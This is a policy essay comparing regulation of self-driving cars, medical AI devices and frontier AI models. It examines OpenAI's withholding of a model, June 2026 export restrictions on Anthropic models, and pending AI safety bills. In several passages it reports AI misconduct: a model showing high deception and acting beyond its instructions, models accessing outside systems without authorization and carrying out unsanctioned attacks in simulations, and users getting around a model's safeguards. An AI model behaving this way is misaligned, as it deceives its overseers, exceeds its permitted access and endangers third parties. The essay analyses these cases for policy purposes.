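Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have sometimes kept a finished model from the public. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

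Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the company's newest model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this advantage against the unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

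No law seems to have required the decision. American law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and none of these reports mentions an order. OpenAI (2026) publishes one framework for its duties under Californian and European law, and a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework includes practices that the law does not require.

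In August, OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, and so needed stronger safeguards.

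OpenAI may also have been thinking about future laws, since it confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But holding the model back was expensive, which makes it less likely that the decision was a publicity stunt. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors had reacted badly to talk of safety problems.

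Jackson approves of the decision but thinks governments should make such choices, because companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models. He also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of GPT-6 Astra, which had met OpenAI's own standard and was already released. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was delayed only briefly and came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

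Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was also voluntary, but the reason was different. The company said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability, and offered it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

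OpenAI's decision resembles Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in May 2026, when the company found that its cars fell short of its own standard. The Mythos case has no close equivalent among cars. A robotaxi that drives better is usually safer, but a model that gets better at hacking can do more harm if someone misuses it. Better engineering alone may therefore not remove the reason for holding a model back.

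### Medical devices with permission but few users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize many kinds of medical software before a company can sell them. By mid-2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most makers only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial showing that patients do better.

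Doctors have been slow to use many medical AI devices. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. By then the FDA had authorized more than 500 AI devices. Tools that assess coronary artery disease accounted for about 67,000 claims, tools that detect diabetic eye disease for about 15,000, and each other use for fewer than 10,000.

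Much of the use of medical AI doesn't appear in insurance claims, because most AI devices have no separate billing code and hospitals often pay for them out of their general budgets. The lack of separate payment also partly explains slow adoption. If a tool helps a radiologist read a scan but the insurer pays the same fee as before, the hospital has to recover the tool's cost another way.

The eye test is a good example because it works without a specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides by itself whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye doctor. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87 percent of those with eye disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of those without it. American doctors got a dedicated billing code for such tests only in 2021. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them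 should have their eyes checked every year or two, so 15,000 claims in more than five years is very few. After the FDA authorized the test, clinics still needed a way to get paid, a suitable camera and staff to use it.

AI that comes with software a hospital already owns has spread much further. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record system. Only 61 percent of those hospitals had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. This supports the view that integration matters, but also suggests that when AI is easy to adopt, hospitals can start using it before they have evidence that it is reliable.

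AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's notes, generally need no FDA authorization. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) reported that doctors in one large Californian medical group used them in 303,266 appointments within ten weeks, about 20 times the number of claims for the eye test in more than five years. Scribes probably spread faster because they needed no authorization and because the doctor reads each note before signing it and can catch errors, as the human does with driver assistance.

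FDA-authorized devices are therefore more like robotaxis in California than in New York. Getting permission takes work, but hundreds of products have received it. For many of them, the main limits now seem to be payment and the effort of fitting them into a clinic's routine.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Prescribing is closer to the situation in New York. State laws generally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so an AI system cannot legally prescribe by itself, however accurate it is. Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets the state relax particular rules for an AI company during a trial. The state has since allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

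On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) describes the pilot in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and human oversight loosens in stages:

| Patients | What the physician does |
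|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The short list is like a robotaxi's operating conditions, and the physician who approves the first prescriptions is like a safety driver. Unlike Waymo's early service in Arizona, Nolla's could not start until the state made an exception. Nolla was willing to start as soon as Utah allowed it, so the law was a binding constraint.

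The stages also indicate how much evidence the pilot will produce. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars, 100 prescriptions without a harmful error would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such errors is below about 3 percent. After 500 such prescriptions, the limit would fall to about 0.6 percent. That may be low enough for acne creams, where a mistake usually means irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, but not for blood thinners, where one wrong dose can kill. A state that opened all prescribing to AI at once would probably be giving permission well before there was evidence that the system was ready, as Texas did with cars.

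Evidence from other states could help distinguish the two limits. If they make the same exception and the service opens there within weeks, their laws were keeping it out. If Utah is willing to permit more drugs but Nolla still prescribes only acne creams in several years, the more likely reason will be reliability or cost.

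## What the car record implies for AI safety rules

Nolla's AI could not prescribe acne treatments in Utah until the state made an exception. Many opponents of AI safety laws fear that new rules will put similar barriers in front of AI in general, and they cite self-driving cars as a warning. In the Washington Examiner, Frazier and Thierer draw this lesson for AI in some detail. Their argument has four steps:

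1. Rules delayed self-driving cars, which are beneficial.
2. AI safety rules resemble those rules in the ways that matter.
3. AI safety rules will therefore delay beneficial AI.
4. The delay will cost more than the harm that the rules prevent.

Officials and companies made similar arguments in 2026. President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary reporting of new AI models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, 2026, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). When the government vetted customers for a new OpenAI model that June, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

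The car record supports the claim that the law delayed self-driving cars in Washington in 2026, but not in most of the country in 2017. The law can explain only a tiny part of the road deaths that Frazier and Thierer cite. They could still be right about AI, because AI rules might cause long delays even if the law did little to delay cars, so we have to look at the AI rules directly.

Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,500 AI proposals pending in April 2026, though they acknowledged that not all were regulatory. The number of proposals is a poor guide to what becomes law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones had failed. The bills that passed mostly required what the industry already did.

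Frazier and Thierer also warn that China could overtake America by giving developers a more consistent legal environment. They credit China's progress in driverless cars partly to a national strategy that leaves room for local experiments. But Chinese cities allowed the cars only in small steps. China's success with cars may suggest that AI developers can do well under strict rules if the rules loosen as the technology improves.

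### What the laws and bills demand

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must do | Nearest equivalent for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force in California since January 2026; due to take effect in New York in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Crash reports to NHTSA and California's disengagement reports |
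| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | American makers' self-certification, with recalls afterwards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in the US Senate | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | California's permits for robotaxis |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft in the US House | Meet government standards, admit government evaluators and pay for certain harms | NHTSA's conditions on Zoox, and the jury verdict against Tesla |

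California's law requires the largest developers to publish frameworks describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely tracks these state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would require developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish a report on each new model's risks and intended uses. They could publish the report on the day they release the model, so the requirement would add work but no waiting period.

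If a developer assigned 20 people to compliance at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year, or 2 percent of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. In 2021, the European Commission forecast that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 comply with the AI Act, or about 4 percent of the system's value. That forecast covered products for uses such as hiring, not frontier models.

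Outside audits would cost more than publishing reports. Under the Great American AI Act, federally licensed organizations would audit developers, and each violation would carry a $1 million penalty. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the Act's "aggressive auditing regime". Six of the largest companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to audits without a law. In September they signed a White House commitment that kept federal policy on self-regulation, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That makes it harder to argue that audits themselves would be ruinous for these companies, though a smaller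 developer might struggle to pay.

Europe is more lenient with AI models than with cars, since a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval and answer to the regulator afterwards. The weakness is that the regulator has to find out what went wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the duty to report depends on one disputed definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. California had a similar problem with Cruise, which had to report its crashes but left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

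Among AI safety rules, only a requirement for approval before release works like the permits that held back robotaxis. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models. The article also covers the FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards but, like the other two bills it covers, would let the government block a dangerous model.

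The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than the MONITOR Act in some ways. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could also require a limit on how fast a model's abilities grow. That provision is meant to cause delay, so the only question is whether the benefits of the delay would outweigh the harms. Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, says that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

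Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Differences between state laws matter less for cars than developers feared, since Waymo runs the same system in eight states, but they could matter more for AI. If Massachusetts bans driverless cars, Waymo can still operate in Arizona, but an AI developer is unlikely to train a different model for each state, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. So far the states have mostly copied one another, which reduces the patchwork problem but may not last. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

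### How the government delayed two models in June 2026

The American government has already delayed the release of AI models, although it has no licensing law for them. On 2 June 2026 an executive order invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of review before release. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to restrict two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

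Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access to the models, even one of its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone. The restrictions ended on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Fable 5 was back in public use on 1 July.

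The public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, only approved customers could use the model. The public got access on 9 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

These cases pass the removal test more clearly than most of the car cases. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5, so it evidently thought the model was ready. Access returned within a day of the restrictions ending, so the government kept the model from the public for about 18 days. The delay to GPT-5.6 was about 13 days, assuming OpenAI would otherwise have released it to everyone on 26 June. By comparison, Waymo waited almost eight months for its final San Francisco permit, and Zoox waited more than eleven months for its commercial exemption.

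Some of the 18 days may reflect a real fault in the model. The Commerce Department acted after reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic worked with officials on their concerns before the restrictions were lifted. But Anthropic lost its product overnight even though it had cooperated with the voluntary process and, according to CEPA, a policy institute, both Britain and the United States had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

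Frazier and Thierer can fairly cite the events of June 2026 as evidence that governments will hold back AI that its makers consider ready. Those events are weaker evidence against the safety laws in the table, because none of those laws caused either delay. Officials instead improvised with export controls and a private request. A licensing law with published tests and a deadline might have shortened the delay, or it might have added another wait before it. Anthropic asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so at least one developer seems to prefer known rules to sudden orders.

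European privacy law provides two earlier examples. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. That summer, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the European Union about two months later than in 180 other countries and territories because an Irish regulator had raised privacy concerns. These delays also lasted weeks or months rather than years.

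### Where AI differs from cars

Most AI products need no permit. A business that builds an agent on an existing model can deploy it the same day, and even the MONITOR Act would require approval only for advanced models. New York, by contrast, forbids robotaxi service itself. An approval rule for frontier models would therefore delay only improvements, and people would keep every AI product they already had.

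A blunt restriction on an AI model does more collateral damage than a similar restriction on a car, because one model serves many uses. A city that bars robotaxis loses only robotaxis, but if a government holds back a model because it is good at hacking, students, programmers and doctors lose the improvement too. Legion, a legal technology company whose business had nothing to do with cyberattacks, sued the American government in June because its Canadian teams had lost access to Anthropic's models.

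A fault in a shared model can also affect thousands of products at once, much as a single software update made cars across Waymo's fleet pass stopped school buses. A wider range of uses therefore increases both the harm from delaying a model and the harm from releasing a faulty one, but we can't tell from the range of uses alone which harm is larger.

The fourth step of the argument is harder to support for AI than for cars. Robotaxis replace human drivers, who sometimes kill people, so a safe robotaxi reduces the same harm that safety rules are meant to prevent. Researchers can compare crashes per mile and estimate how many more injuries would result from a year's delay. A frontier model might help to cure diseases and also help someone attack a hospital's computers. Researchers have no common measure for that benefit and that risk, and no equivalent of the human crash rate to compare the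 risk with.

Frazier and Thierer write that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should guide policy. This is reasonable for robotaxis, which now have a long record. But if nobody has used an AI model yet, its benefits are speculative too. A rule based only on results would have to let people use the model first, which is safe only if they can correct its mistakes afterwards.

### What a fixed wait costs when progress is fast

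Waiting a year for permission in 2017 would have cost robotaxi passengers nothing, because no company was ready. AI models are improving so quickly that a wait of the same length could be very costly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task they can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. Over a wait of $t$ months, task length grows by a factor of

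$$2^{t/3.6}$$

| Length of wait | Where it comes from | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 | 1.12 times |
| 30 days | The longest review under the June executive order | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | The review reportedly planned before companies lobbied against it | 1.8 times |
| Almost 8 months | Waymo's wait to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | 4.6 times |
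| 1 year | An illustration | 10 times |
| 18 months | The time before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start | 32 times |

If every model had to wait a year before release, the public would always be a little over three doublings behind. When the newest models could do a 30-hour task, the public would have models that could do a three-hour task. The developers might still use the new models internally, and, as Chatham House points out, stopping a model just before release does not slow the research behind it. A long wait could therefore give AI companies a large advantage over everyone else without making their own use of the models any safer.

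These figures exaggerate what people would lose by waiting in some ways. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as useful. Hospitals and businesses also take years to adopt new tools, so many of them wouldn't have used the newest model during the wait. Most of the loss would fall on programmers and researchers, who tend to switch to better models within days.

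Fast progress is also a problem for people who want stricter rules. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled five times by then, so a test that officials designed for today's models might be useless.

A rule can let a developer release a model as soon as it passes a test, instead of imposing a fixed wait. AI tests can run much faster than road tests because an evaluator can run many copies of a model at once. By the method that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, 300,000 attempts without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. If each attempt takes an hour, 1,000 copies would finish in under two weeks. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years for the corresponding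 test of fatal crashes. The AI test is informative only if its tasks resemble real use, and a mismatch of this kind was the problem with the sepsis tool. A thorough test could still fit into a 30-day review.

Setting a deadline for the government can also prevent long waits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Washington's robotaxi bill has a similar provision. Such a review becomes a formality if the agency has too few staff, but a review without a deadline can drag on for years, as General Motors found with its Bolt. Hiring more evaluators helps in both cases.

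### Who might misuse the power to approve

The history of self-driving cars partly supports Frazier and Thierer's warning about protectionist state laws. In New York, much of the opposition to robotaxis was about drivers' jobs rather than safety. AI threatens many more occupations than robotaxis do. If an agency had to approve every advanced model, groups that expected to lose work could present their objections as safety concerns and press it to refuse.

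The June restrictions raised a different worry, that officials might use the power to punish a company. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. CEPA sees a pattern of the administration increasing the pressure each time Anthropic declines a government request. The restrictions on OpenAI count against this reading, since OpenAI had no such dispute. Concern about hacking probably explains much of what happened. Still, an agency that can stop a product within 90 minutes has a powerful threat to use in any other dispute with the company that makes it.

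Developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. CSIS's finding that the successful state bills resembled existing industry practice also suggests that developers have had more influence over AI safety law than workers whose jobs are at risk. If so, these laws are more likely to be too weak than to cause long delays, for now.

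A law can limit these risks by how it assigns power. Washington's revised robotaxi bill deals with jobs openly and separately from safety. An AI law could do the same, and tell the safety agency to consider only the results of published tests. Opponents could still lobby the legislature, but they would find it harder to stop a model that had passed those tests.

### Harm that a recall cannot undo

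American car law relies heavily on fixing defects after a vehicle is on the road. The same approach suits many AI faults. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, for example, the company can correct the model and compensate the customer. A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, is even easier to withdraw than a car. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline everywhere in about a day, while Waymo needed almost two weeks to install its school-bus fix across its fleet.

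A recall works much less well if a developer has published a model for anyone to download, or a thief has copied it, because the developer cannot get it back. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about harm that has already spread, such as stolen medical records or, in the worst case, a disease that someone made with the model's help. These cases are the best argument that supporters of approval before release have, because a check after the first disaster would be too late.

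The evidence for such disasters consists mainly of warning signs. Ziosi describes models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. These incidents make a serious attack more plausible, but we can't tell from them how likely one is or whether a review would prevent it. The June reviews of Fable 5 are not very reassuring, since two governments examined the model and people still reported ways around its safeguards.

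We can at least work out how much a review would have to achieve. Let $b$ be the extra value per day of a new model over the one people already have, $t$ the length of the review in days, $H$ the cost of a disaster and $\Delta p$ the amount by which the review reduces its probability. The review is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times H > b \times t$$

Suppose a new model would be worth an extra $50 million a day. A 30-day review would then cost $1.5 billion. If the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $500 billion, the review has to reduce the probability of that disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. A year-long review would cost about $18 billion and would have to reduce the probability by almost 4 percentage points. Short reviews are therefore much easier to justify than long ones, even for people who take the risk seriously.

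Nobody can measure $\Delta p$ for an event that has never happened, so people can justify almost any delay by assuming a large enough disaster, or reject every review by assuming that disaster is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be premature to pass aggressive laws against catastrophic AI, because lawmakers would probably aim at the wrong risks. Paul Ohm agrees in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, and puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology.

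That objection is reasonable against a year-long wait but weak against disclosure. Lawmakers who don't know which risks are real need information, and SB 53 was designed to produce it while causing little delay. The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for a few abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, where a recall would come too late. It does not extend to every flaw a new model might have.

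### Whether rules build trust

Some supporters of regulation argue that safety rules don't slow AI down, because people will use AI sooner if they believe someone is checking it. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers wrote that leading AI companies had broken the public's trust "time and again" and that voluntary commitments were not enough (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. The letter contains no data on whether such measures would increase adoption.

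Smith makes a related argument about cars. Because a regulator cannot observe millions of miles before a launch, he thinks the best available sign of a safe system is a trustworthy company. Such a company explains why it believes its cars are safe and provides data that others can check. Cruise shows how much a company can lose when officials stop believing it, but this is evidence about honesty more than about regulation. Waymo publishes reliable mileage data without a law requiring it, and Cruise misled officials even though the law required it to report.

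Robotaxis' success in California is weak evidence that strict rules make people more willing to ride. San Francisco's density and Waymo's long presence there explain much of that success, and Waymo also attracts passengers in Texas, where the state required very little for years. The theory fits chatbots even less well, since they were popular well before California passed SB 53.

Trust probably matters more where mistakes do more harm. A person can try a chatbot and ignore a bad answer, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool needs some reason to rely on it before using it on patients. An independent audit could supply that reason and save each hospital from doing its own tests. A few of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey ranked compliance and user trust as their main problem, though it was not the most common one.

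Unpredictable rules can have the opposite effect. After the June restrictions showed that a government could cut off access to a model, HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for suddenly losing American models they depend on. A company in Canada or Germany that follows this advice may buy a less capable model from elsewhere, or delay using AI for anything important, even though the American model hasn't changed.

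The audits due to start by the end of 2026 could provide better evidence of whether a lack of trust is holding businesses back. If it is, favorable published results should lead businesses in medicine and banking to use audited models for more serious work, and to do so faster than businesses where errors do less harm. If those in medicine and banking carry on as before, they were probably waiting for something else, such as better reliability or lower costs.
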